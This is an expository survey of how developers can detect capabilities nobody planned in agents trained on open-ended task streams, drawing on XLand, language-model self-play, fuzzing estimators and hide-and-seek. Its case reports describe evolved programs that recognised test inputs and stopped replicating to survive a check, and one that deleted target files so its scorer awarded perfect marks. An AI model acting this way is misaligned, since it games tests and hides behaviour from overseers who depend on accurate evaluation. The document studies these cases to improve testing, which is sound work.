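# Detecting unplanned capabilities in agents trained on open-ended task streams

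## What open-ended training is and why it yields capabilities nobody planned

Open-ended training trains artificial agents on a stream of tasks that a program continually generates and adjusts as the agents improve. Most of it uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes an environment and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that determines the next action from what the agent has observed, and in modern systems a neural network implements that rule. Reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more of it.

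For a long time, researchers picked a game such as Go or StarCraft and trained an agent on it, so they knew what the agent had practised. Two techniques can instead be combined into a task generator, a program that produces training tasks without a fixed list. The first, procedural generation, uses software to build levels from rules and random numbers. The second, an automatic curriculum, picks among those levels according to how the agent is doing, and drops those that have become too easy or are still too hard. A developer can describe such a generator completely and still not know what the agent has learned to do. Some of what it has learned will be unplanned capabilities, which are things the developers neither set as a training target nor listed for testing in advance.

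### A task in XLand

The running example here is XLand, a space of game worlds built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). The worlds are three-dimensional, with simulated physics. Up to three players walk around in first-person view and carry objects, which come in three colours (black, purple, yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid, slab). Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a rival from the world for three seconds. An episode lasts 900 steps, about two minutes of play.

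A task consists of a world (the landscape and the starting position of everything in it), a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. Changing only the other players' policies can change the skill a task requires. Suppose the agent must hold either a purple sphere or a yellow one. If a rival grabs the purple sphere and runs, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the rival attacks on sight with its gadget, the agent does better to hide or strike first.

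Goals follow a small formal language. Its atoms are relations that hold or fail at any given moment: a thing is near another thing, a thing is on a floor of some colour, a player holds a thing, a player sees a thing. Each relation also has a negation. Relations joined by "and" make an option, and options joined by "or" make a goal. One such goal could read:

```
(   near(purple sphere, yellow cube)
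    AND NOT hold(opponent, purple sphere) )
OR
(   on(black pyramid, orange floor)
    AND see(me, opponent) )
```

The agent earns 1 for each step in which all the relations in at least one option hold, and 0 otherwise. Formally, the reward in state s is maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s), where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if the j-th relation of option i holds and 0 otherwise. The agent receives its own goal as an input but sees neither the other players' goals nor its running score, so it has to judge from the image it sees whether it has succeeded.

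Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 relations, combined into goals of three options with three relations each, give more than 10³⁷ distinct two-player games. A world of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. The agent in their opening example had trained on 700,000 games. Someone could log those games, but the log would be a list of 700,000 short formulas, and a reader could learn almost nothing from it about the other possible games.

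The training software selected the 700,000 automatically. For each candidate task, it ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that pressed buttons at random. It accepted the task only if the agent seldom scored high, the agent reliably did better than the random policy, and random play was not enough to do well. The thresholds also changed during training. The researchers trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds for "high" and "better", and whenever one agent outperformed another on every measure, the software replaced the weaker agent's network and thresholds with copies of the stronger agent's, making small mutations to the thresholds. From the third of five generations onwards, the stream moved towards stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although nobody had specified that change. Developers still have good reason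 to accept such drift, because when Stooke and colleagues switched off the adaptive choice of tasks and kept everything else, performance on the agent's weaker tasks fell by about 65 per cent.

### Capability and behaviour

An agent's behaviour is what it is seen to do in a given set of runs, while its capability is what it can do given some suitable input, goal or small amount of further training. One success can show that the agent is able to do something at least sometimes, but a thousand runs without a success may only mean that nothing in those runs called for that capability.

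In XLand, for example, the generator never produced a training world in which a raised floor had no way up. Stooke and colleagues built such a world by hand, placed a purple pyramid on the upper floor, and gave the agent the goal of getting near it. The agent searched, then began to throw objects about, and after some seconds a slab landed propped against the upper floor. The agent froze the slab with its gadget and walked up, a behaviour that no recording of training could have contained.

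The episode may show that the agent can build a ramp. The researchers suggest a more modest explanation, that the agent habitually throws objects around when it has no better move. In that case, the episode shows only that the agent can recognise and use a ramp that formed by chance, which is a lesser capability. One episode is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the same problem applies to any capability inferred from a single striking run.

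"A small amount of further training" is also a vague phrase, and enough training can teach a network almost anything, so it helps to compare the trained agent with one that starts from scratch. Stooke and colleagues gave their trained agent 100 million further steps on a new task, which took around 30 minutes on their equipment. They saw drastic gains in some cases where an agent starting from scratch often failed completely. In those cases, the trained agent must have used something it learned in its earlier training.

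Unplanned capabilities can stay out of sight in three ways, and an invented example of each will make the difference plain.

Some unplanned capabilities appear during training, but nobody notices them. For example, an agent that plays collecting games might learn to trap its rival in a corner until time runs out. It could do this in thousands of runs without being caught, because the scores the training software records look fine and no engineer watches the recordings.

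Other unplanned capabilities appear only in situations that training never produced. Suppose the task generator always places a key near each locked door during training. If the agent is later placed in a building without a key, it might pile up crates and climb over the wall.

A latent skill is harder to detect, because it does not appear in ordinary tests until somebody supplies a new goal, a new prompt or brief further training. For example, a delivery robot might learn to predict where pedestrians will walk so that it can avoid them, without ever being ordered to follow anyone. If it were then told to stay ten metres behind a particular person, or trained to do so for an hour, it could use the same predictions to track that person.

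These cases differ in what a developer would have to do to discover the capability. The cornered rival is already in the saved data, and finding it takes attention. To see the crates, someone has to think of removing the key. Testing the robot in more buildings and streets, however well chosen, would not reveal its skill at tracking, because the developer has to change the order it is given or the network itself. Real cases will often fit more than one of these categories (a new order is also, in a sense, a new situation), but the effort needed rises roughly from the first to the last.

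### Why designers influence the result only indirectly

All machine learning produces surprises, but Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended training leaves the designer further removed from the product. They distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including that nothing goes wrong. The explicit incentives are what the designer writes into the algorithm. The agent incentives are what the finished agent in effect pursues, if it can learn.

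In ordinary training, the explicit incentive nearly restates the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended system, the explicit incentive is more of a guess about which conditions will produce the desired result. The main example is biological evolution, treated as if its purpose had been to produce intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, not intelligence. The resulting humans act on hunger and sexual desire, which once served reproduction well, but they now satisfy sexual desire while using birth control.

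The scheme fits XLand neatly. The ideal objective was an agent that copes with any task in the space. The explicit incentives were the reward for satisfied goals, the filter that accepted or rejected tasks, and the rule for which agents to copy. For the first two generations the researchers even used a reward that nobody would want in a finished product: it paid the agent for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. They were betting that this would teach the agent to meddle with its surroundings, and it did. The resulting agent scored at least something on 91 per cent of the test tasks, though it did poorly on many of them, and later generations, with the normal reward, built on it. (Perhaps the throwing of objects in the world without a ramp goes back to this stage. That is a guess.)

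Unplanned capabilities arise from the gaps between the levels. XLand's reward depends on whether a relation holds, not on how the agent brought it about, so training reinforces any method that works, including methods no designer imagined. The filter then favours tasks the agent has begun to succeed at but hasn't mastered, so what the agent happens to have learned helps determine what it practises next. A test plan derived from the ideal objective will cover the skills the designer hoped for but may miss the others.

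Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer's position to that of someone who regulates an economy. Their evidence on control is mixed, and they do not conclude that it is hopeless. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond very well to later shaping. But the cane toads that people released in Australia caused ecological havoc without affecting the pest they were meant to control. Ecoffet and colleagues also propose an experiment to measure how far two open-ended runs diverge when they start from the same point.

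Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim, in the International Conference on Machine Learning paper *Position*, that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. This is close to true by their definition, which counts a system as open-ended only if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer who can still learn from them. The evidence is much more mixed on whether any system that people actually train meets this definition.

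### Who trains this way now

Sheth and colleagues write that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and they place current agents on a continuum that starts with static models. Since 2025, much of the published work has moved from game-playing networks to large language models, which start with broad knowledge learned from human text.

The best-known scheme of this kind is *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which a single language model sets its own exercises and solves them. Each exercise concerns a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. The model is shown part of this and must work out the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. A Python interpreter checks the answers. The reward for proposing an exercise is zero if the model's own attempts always succeed or always fail, and otherwise 1 minus its success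 rate, so an exercise that it solves one time in eight earns a reward of 0.875. The researchers supplied only one exercise at the outset, a program that returns its input unchanged.

A programming language can in principle express any computation, so this stream has no ceiling. In practice, it is limited to those three kinds of exercise, programs must give the same output every time, and the checker rejects any that use certain sensitive software packages. Training still improved the model at more than these exercises. Two versions with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average in mathematics, while comparison models trained on human-curated coding problems gained 0.65. Zhao and colleagues included mathematics in their tests, so this was not strictly an unplanned capability, but a list of the exercise types would have been a poor guide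 to what improved. Some of the gain may be a latent skill of the starting model, learned from human text and drawn out by the self-made exercises.

Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), is less open-ended than it first appears. It is built on Gemini, Google's language model, and most of its training data were recordings of people playing. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that came mainly from human participants. Both stages used a fixed set of three research environments and seven commercial games. The team tested the resulting agent in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates on request. In an additional, open-ended stage, one Gemini model sets tasks in a new world, another scores video of the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the scored attempts. The SIMA Team present this as a first step,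 and began with a fixed set of tasks to measure improvement separately from task-setting.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest stream so far. A generator searches over every data-producing process that a computer can run, looking for sequences at the edge of what a second model can predict. The second model never trains on natural data, yet its predictions of natural data improve steadily with more computing. The paper describes this work as an initial proof of concept, and the trained model only predicts sequences rather than acting in a world.

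A generator that could produce anything may still keep producing similar things. Several groups have studied R-Zero, a framework in which one model writes questions and another learns by answering them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) measured the variety of word pairs in the questions and found that it dropped from 35 to below 20 within the first 50 training steps. Even a steady score would not show that the questions were still varied, because *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the question-writer stagnates early and that standard diversity measures miss it. *R-Diverse* (2026) explains how this can happen. Questions may differ in wording but require the same reasoning, and a rule that requires variety within each batch lets old questions return in later ones. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*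 (2025) found a related problem in the Absolute Zero scheme, where the exercises get harder while the model's answers become less varied.

The language-model streams of 2025 and 2026 are open-ended in design but often rather narrow in operation. This makes it only partly easier to tell what such a model can do, because although the model has practised less than the number of distinct questions implies, the transfer to mathematics suggests that it can do more than it practised. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) also lists work that extends the same loop of questioner and solver from puzzles to the use of software tools. Most of the models in these experiments were small, and larger ones may gain more. In the Absolute Zero runs, a model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points overall, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2.

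## Why a fixed test suite covers less as the task generator grows

To find out what an agent can do, developers usually start with a held-out suite, a fixed set of test tasks kept out of training. Any such suite is small compared with the space of possible tasks. In a toy version of XLand's goal language with 100 relations, there are 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 ways to choose three relations for an option, and about 7 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose three such options for a goal. This count includes some self-contradictory goals and some equivalent ones, but it leaves out the worlds and opponents, which multiply the number of tasks further.

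The number of goals also grows much faster than the vocabulary. A goal has nine slots to fill, so the count rises roughly with the ninth power of the number of relations. Ten extra relations bring it to about 1.7 × 10¹⁵, and an unchanged suite then contains less than half the share of goals it did before. With 200 relations, about as many as XLand has, the share is more than 500 times smaller. (For XLand's two-player games, the theorem that Stooke and colleagues prove puts the count between about 2 × 10³⁴ and 5 × 10³⁶. Their published figure of more than 10³⁷ is therefore slightly too high, though the argument doesn't depend on the difference.)

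A random sample of 1,000 tasks is enough to estimate an agent's average success rate to within about three percentage points, whether the task space holds a million tasks or 10³⁶, but it is likely to miss rare skills. Suppose that one task in 100,000 requires a certain skill. A random suite of 1,678 tasks, the number of world-game pairs in XLand's test set, has only a 1.7 per cent chance of including such a task. The suite would need about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance.

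Different tasks can also require the same capabilities. Coverage, the share of an agent's capabilities that a set of tests would reveal, could therefore be high even if the suite contains a tiny fraction of the tasks. Replacing a purple sphere with a yellow one, for example, creates a new goal but requires hardly any new skill. Stooke and colleagues prove that a small edit to a goal can change how competitive a game is by only a limited amount, so similar goals do have something in common. But their result concerns the formal pattern of rewards, not what a player has to do to earn them. Removing the only ramp from a world is a small edit, but a player who could have walked up must then build a way up. The 7 × 10¹⁴ goals must require far fewer distinct skills, but nobody knows how many.

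### What XLand's test set left out

Stooke and colleagues expected a purely random sample to represent this space badly, so they selected the worlds for their automatic test set more carefully. They let a world generator develop alongside an agent that was learning to find an object, saved the worlds from each stage, and sampled evenly across the stages to get a range from simple landscapes to complicated ones. They also added worlds with features they had rarely observed, such as a single central island or door-like gaps between areas. Every world holds twelve objects, one for each combination of colour and shape.

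Candidate games were grouped by how competitive and how balanced they were, and equal numbers were taken from each group. Within each group, the numbers of options and relations were also balanced. Games in which the agent's goal always holds or never can were removed. This left 1,678 world-game pairs. The agent plays each pair with seven different sets of co-player behaviour, including a player that stands still and one that acts at random, which makes 11,746 tasks in total.

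The researchers also wanted a person to be able to understand each game quickly, so they allowed at most three options per goal, three relations per option and six different relations across all the goals in a game. The last limit excludes nearly all the goals in the toy count, because three quarters of them use nine different relations and fewer than one in a thousand use six or fewer. The test set also has no single-player games and no worlds with an object missing.

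These are sensible choices for tracking progress, but they spread the tests evenly only over features that the researchers could name and calculate. If a skill depends on some other feature, chance determines whether any test requires it. Stooke and colleagues report percentiles of a normalised score instead of an average, which they warn can hide failures on tasks that take up little of the task space. An average hides rare successes in the same way.

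### The suite as an observer frozen in time

So far, the agent has stayed the same while the space of tasks grew. In open-ended training the agent changes as well, and a formal definition of open-endedness helps to describe what this does to a suite. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be aircraft designs or successive checkpoints of an agent (saved copies from different moments in its training). An observer studies the artefacts up to time t and builds a model that predicts later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that model on the artefact at time T, and E its expected value. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

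```
Novelty:       for every t and every T > t, there is a T' > T
               such that E[ℓ(t, T')] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability:  for all t < t' < T,
               E[ℓ(t', T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]
```

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something later that is harder to predict. Learnability means that an observer who keeps watching predicts better than one who stopped. Random noise on a television isn't novel, because once the observer has learned its statistics, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels isn't learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

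Hughes and colleagues count AdA, DeepMind's successor to the XLand agent, as open-ended for a person trying to predict which capabilities its next checkpoint will show. They limit this claim to about the first month of training, after which the novelty levelled off because the task space was not rich enough and the network not large enough to sustain it. Language models trained on a fixed collection of data don't meet the definition for an observer who can model that collection, although they may seem to meet it for a human reader with a limited memory.

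The tasks in a suite written at time t reflect what the team could imagine then, so the suite is like an observer whose knowledge stops at t. If later checkpoints keep acquiring skills that nobody could have predicted, the suite will have no tasks that require some of those skills. The team also chooses what to score, much as the observer described by Hughes and colleagues chooses an error measure and so decides which features of an artefact to predict. If the team records only reward, two agents that earn the same reward by quite different methods will look identical.

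One difference between a fixed suite and the observer is that the suite's failure is harder to notice. Anyone who compares the observer's predictions with events will see the error grow, but a suite makes no predictions to compare. An agent with a hundred new skills may get the same score as before, or full marks, and nothing in the score would show that the suite missed those skills. This has happened with frontier language models on many suites.

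Other differences favour the suite. A task can bring out a skill that its author never considered, as the world without a ramp did, and an old suite can still measure improvement in the skills it covers. The definition requires only that some later artefact be less predictable, and it sets no rate at which this must happen. A suite written after AdA's novelty had levelled off might have stayed useful for a long time. The learnability condition also gives a reason to rewrite suites, since a team that has watched more of the training should choose better tasks. But neither condition limits how badly even an up-to-date observer may predict the next checkpoint.

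Sheth and colleagues use a frozen observer to describe how a safety certificate can lapse. Rₜ(A) is the harm that the observer expects from artefact A, given its knowledge Mₜ at time t. A certifier accepts any artefact for which Rₜ(A) is at most a threshold ε. Certification fails if one artefact falls within the threshold and a later one exceeds it. Novelty alone does not cause this failure, because an unpredictable artefact may be harmless. Both harm estimates are based on what the observer knew at t, so strictly the formula describes a lapse that the observer could foresee. A skill that no test reveals is a harder case, because the estimated harm stays low whatever the real harm is.

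### Estimating how much is missing

The definition gives no way to calculate how much a suite misses at a particular moment. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet found. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect from another two years of trapping. The answer, in the form that Good and Toulmin later gave it, comes from adding and subtracting the counts in turn:

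```
118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − 22 + 20 − 19
    + 20 − 15 + 12 − 14 + 6 − 12 + 6  =  75
```

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) shows why this odd-looking sum works. Suppose a species is caught λ times on average in two years of trapping, and catches follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events. The chance of missing it in the first two years and catching it in the next two is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)). As a series, this is e^(−λ)(λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). The terms are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the first period, with alternating signs. Summing them over all species gives the expected number of species caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on. Corbet's table gives an estimate of each number.

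For a future sample t times as large as the first, the Good–Toulmin formula is

```
new types  ≈  t·Φ₁ − t²·Φ₂ + t³·Φ₃ − …
```

where Φᵢ is the number of types seen exactly i times. It works well up to t = 1. Beyond that, the powers of t grow so quickly that a few common species can swamp the result. Orlitsky and colleagues reduce the weight of the later terms and prove that the improved estimator works for values of t up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size. They also prove that no method can do much better for every possible distribution. Going from ten thousand observations to a million therefore extends the reach of the estimate by only about half.

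A related estimator, named after Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives this chance as roughly Φ₁/n, where Φ₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. Suppose a developer watches 10,000 runs of a finished agent, sorts them by behaviour, and finds 40 behaviours that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent.

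This figure is useful and easy to compute from any large set of runs. It estimates how often new behaviour will turn up, but not how many new behaviours there are, so it does not measure coverage. For example, 0.4 per cent of runs could contain twenty unseen behaviours or two thousand much rarer ones. The estimate also applies only to the conditions sampled. If all 10,000 worlds had a ramp, it cannot be extended to worlds without one.

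### What goes wrong when training shifts the distribution

Both estimators assume that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. This is reasonable for a finished agent tested on tasks from a fixed generator, but it fails during open-ended training, when both the agent and the tasks keep changing. The estimate of 75 new species for Corbet's second two years would have been unreliable if new species had evolved in that time, or if he had moved his traps to another island. In XLand, the stream drifted towards more competitive games from the third generation onwards, so we cannot use a count of behaviours from the second generation to estimate the chance of a new one in the fourth.

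Software testers have measured this kind of error. In fuzzing, a program generates large numbers of inputs and feeds them to the software under test. *STADS* (2018) treats each newly reached part of the code as a new species and uses the ecologists' estimators. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a fuzzing campaign has found no error, Good–Turing gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. The simplest fuzzers draw inputs from a fixed distribution, which suits the estimators. A greybox fuzzer instead bases later inputs on which code earlier ones reached, much as XLand's filter uses the agent's results to choose its next tasks.

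When a fuzzing campaign uses feedback, its chance of finding a particular error rises as it goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fuzzing without feedback systematically underestimate the remaining risk in such campaigns by a wide margin. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below an acceptable level might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

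In the *STADS* experiments, the bias was largest in the first 12 hours, while the campaign was discovering many new paths, and shrank as discovery slowed. Open-ended training is meant to keep discovery from slowing, so the bias may stay large there. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) registered a plan to test a possible remedy, which is to wait until the number of types seen once equals the number seen twice, when the bias may have become small enough to ignore. They published the plan in February 2026, before they had results, and they acknowledge that the bias may instead level off or even rise again.

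An estimator can also overstate the remaining risk if it ignores how parts of a program depend on one another. For example, a statement inside a condition runs only if the condition holds. Skills depend on one another too, since an agent can't build a ramp before it can carry a slab. It's therefore hard to tell even whether the estimate for an agent in training is too high or too low.

A developer can avoid the moving distribution by freezing a checkpoint and drawing fresh runs from a fixed set of conditions. The result applies to that checkpoint under those conditions, and further training makes it out of date. The same counts can help a developer judge whether an automated survey of a model is still finding much.

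### An attempt with language models

Language models that have finished training suit this approach better. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used it in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* to estimate how many mathematical theorems such models can name. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 theorems, checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Toulmin formula to predict what would appear in 100 times as many answers.

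Across their experiments, which also covered diseases, document searches and open-ended prompts, they conclude that models typically express only 20 to 50 per cent of their estimated knowledge. The estimates also changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o only 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. More of GPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely, and the formula gives a higher estimate of unseen items when more of the observed ones are rare.

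The totals may be unreliable. Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of their data and predicting it from the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the checks extended to at most three times the observed sample, while the reported totals extend to 100 times. The guarantee from Orlitsky and colleagues covers a range that grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 13 for 600,000 answers, so it offers little assurance at 100 times. The estimates did stop growing much at around 80 times. The totals also depended on the prompt, rising when prompts were clearer or requested more theorems at once.

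Some of the results are hard to believe as measures of knowledge. The method estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew 201 theorems and that a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters knew 1,331. Claude probably kept listing the same famous theorems, so that the method measured how varied its lists were. This matters for detecting unplanned capabilities because an agent that nearly always uses one method will appear to have few others, even if it could use many when that method fails.

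Li and colleagues limit the method to items that someone can count and check. Knowing a theorem's name doesn't imply understanding it, and they say that identifying the techniques in a proof is generally hard to automate. An agent's skills are similarly hard to count. Corbet had an existing classification of butterflies, but a developer must decide whether propping up a slab and propping up a pyramid are one skill or two, and the estimate depends on that decision.

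### Could a few general abilities be enough?

A few general abilities may account for nearly all of an agent's performance. If so, a small suite could measure those abilities and predict performance on other tasks, and the vast number of possible tasks would matter much less.

There is good evidence for this among language models. Researchers apply factor analysis, or the related method of principal components, to many models' scores on many tests to find how few underlying quantities can account for the differences. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that one component explains nearly 80 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that explains 75 per cent across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024)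 also finds 75 per cent on eight tests in Danish. The gains in mathematics that the Absolute Zero models made from programming exercises also support this.

Other analyses find that one factor is not enough to explain test scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) finds three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension is the largest, accounting for 33 per cent of the variance that the tests share, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a general factor explains 65.6 per cent of the variation on twelve tests, but a model with only that factor fitted the scores poorly, so the researchers had to add a factor for specialised knowledge, reading and writing.

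Even the highest of these figures leaves plenty of room for surprises. If a general factor explains 75 per cent of the variance on a test, knowing a model's general level halves the typical error in predicting its score (√0.25 = 0.5), which is useful but a poor substitute for running the test. The figure is also an average over the tests in the table, so it may not hold for a skill that none of them measures. Even when a benchmark includes a rare skill, that skill may hardly affect the score. If 3 questions in 1,000 require it, a model with the skill gains at most 0.3 percentage points over an otherwise identical model without it.

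*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its result partly as a criticism of current testing, because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. On that reading, the single factor partly reflects how people choose tests. The factor also depends on which models are compared. The studies compare weak models with strong ones, and a general factor explains much of such large differences. It would probably explain less of the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints from one training run, because their general level is almost the same even if only the later one has learned to build a ramp.

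## Case reports of capabilities found by accident

Researchers learned much of what they know about unplanned capabilities by accident. While working on another question, they noticed a score that looked wrong or a strange recording, and traced it to something nobody had thought the system could do. Many of the early cases come from digital evolution, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. A fitness function, the counterpart of reward in reinforcement learning, usually determines which candidates count as better.

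For decades these stories circulated mainly by word of mouth, because a surprise often ruined the experiment it occurred in and journals tend to publish the version that finally worked. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them, chosen from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists. The contributors are co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

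"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its surprises into four classes. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. In the second, the candidates exploited a bug in the simulator or the hardware. The third contains legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researcher thought possible, and the fourth contains results that resemble something in biology. The classes are based on how the researcher's expectation failed, so they give little information about how much the evolved system could do, which varies a great deal from case to case.

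### Five cases from digital evolution

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Their fitness was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed, and some added a somersault to get further. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. The case shows a flaw in the score more than a capability in the creatures, since falling over is hardly a skill.

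Charles Ofria's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on tests. He was studying how digital organisms (small self-copying programs) cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from getting better at replicating. His system tested each new mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while, then rose. Ofria discovered that he had been using the same inputs in every test, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating.

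He then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as in the normal environment, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now performed the tasks that speed up replication only some of the time, at random. An organism that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test. This requires no intention to deceive, because the rule deleted only the fast mutants that performed those tasks during the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

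A third case comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could play on squares extremely far away. It won many games by opening with such a move, because the opposing programs expanded their board representations to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. A test of board-game skill would not have covered crashing the opponent's software.

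In a fourth case, researchers evolved programs to match a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring function gave every candidate a perfect score when the files were missing. The scores therefore could not be used to identify the program that had deleted them.

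In the fifth case, researchers were searching for many different ways for a robot arm to move a small box. They disabled the gripper so that the arm could not grasp the box, and they expected clumsy pushing. Instead, the search found movements that struck the box in just the right way to force the gripper open, after which the arm held the box firmly and could carry it. The same search method also produced a six-legged robot that walked without using its feet.

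All but one of these systems had a fixed goal, so they are not evidence about open-ended training specifically. Thomas Ray's Tierra, from 1990, is closer to open-ended training. It had no fitness function. Self-copying programs competed for computing resources, so each program's neighbours were part of the problem it faced. Ray expected that adjusting the system might take years, but the first time it ran without crashing, it produced parasites, which lacked code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Programs immune to these parasites also evolved, as did programs that captured the parasites' processor time.

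### Hide-and-seek

The best-documented case in reinforcement learning has a similar structure. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek against one another. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in a simulated space with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms that change from game to game. Agents can move, grab objects, and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

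A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. After that, every hider earns 1 per step if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents that stray too far from the play area receive a penalty of 10. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps. Both sides are learning, so each new strategy on one side changes the task for the other.

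The first five episode counts below come from Baker and colleagues, and the last comes from *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, for which Quanta Magazine interviewed members of the team.

| Stage | Episodes so far | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | Hiders flee and seekers pursue |
| Shelter building | about 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
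| Ramp use | about 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| Ramp defence | about 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| Box surfing | about 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the shelter and jump in |
| Surf defence | about 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages did not surprise them, and they suspected that the run was over. Box surfing then took another 270 million episodes to appear, well over twice as many as all the earlier stages combined. If the team had stopped at 200 million episodes, which would have been reasonable given what they expected, they would have published a list of four stages and had no reason to doubt it.

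Surfing is possible because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allows this whether or not the agent is on the ground. If the agent stands on a box and grabs it, the force moves both of them. The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, and the hiders have locked the ramps, but seekers can still walk up a locked ramp. So a seeker drags a box to the locked ramp at the edge of the play area, walks up the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the shelter.

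The team also logged how the agents used objects, but box movement in the main part of the game rose only slightly with surfing. The statistic recorded the furthest that any box moved during a game, so a ride would not change it if an agent had dragged a box further along the floor in the same game. Baker and colleagues add that a measure of absolute movement does not include direction. The hiders' response was easier to see, because they locked more boxes during the preparation phase. But teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, so the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned this defence, and anyone who looked only at the reward would have concluded that they were getting worse.

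The number of stages also depended on how much the environment varied. All six appeared with random walls, four appeared without walls, and two appeared without walls and with one agent on each side. The skills seen in a simplified version of an environment are thus a poor guide to what the same algorithm and reward will produce in the full version.

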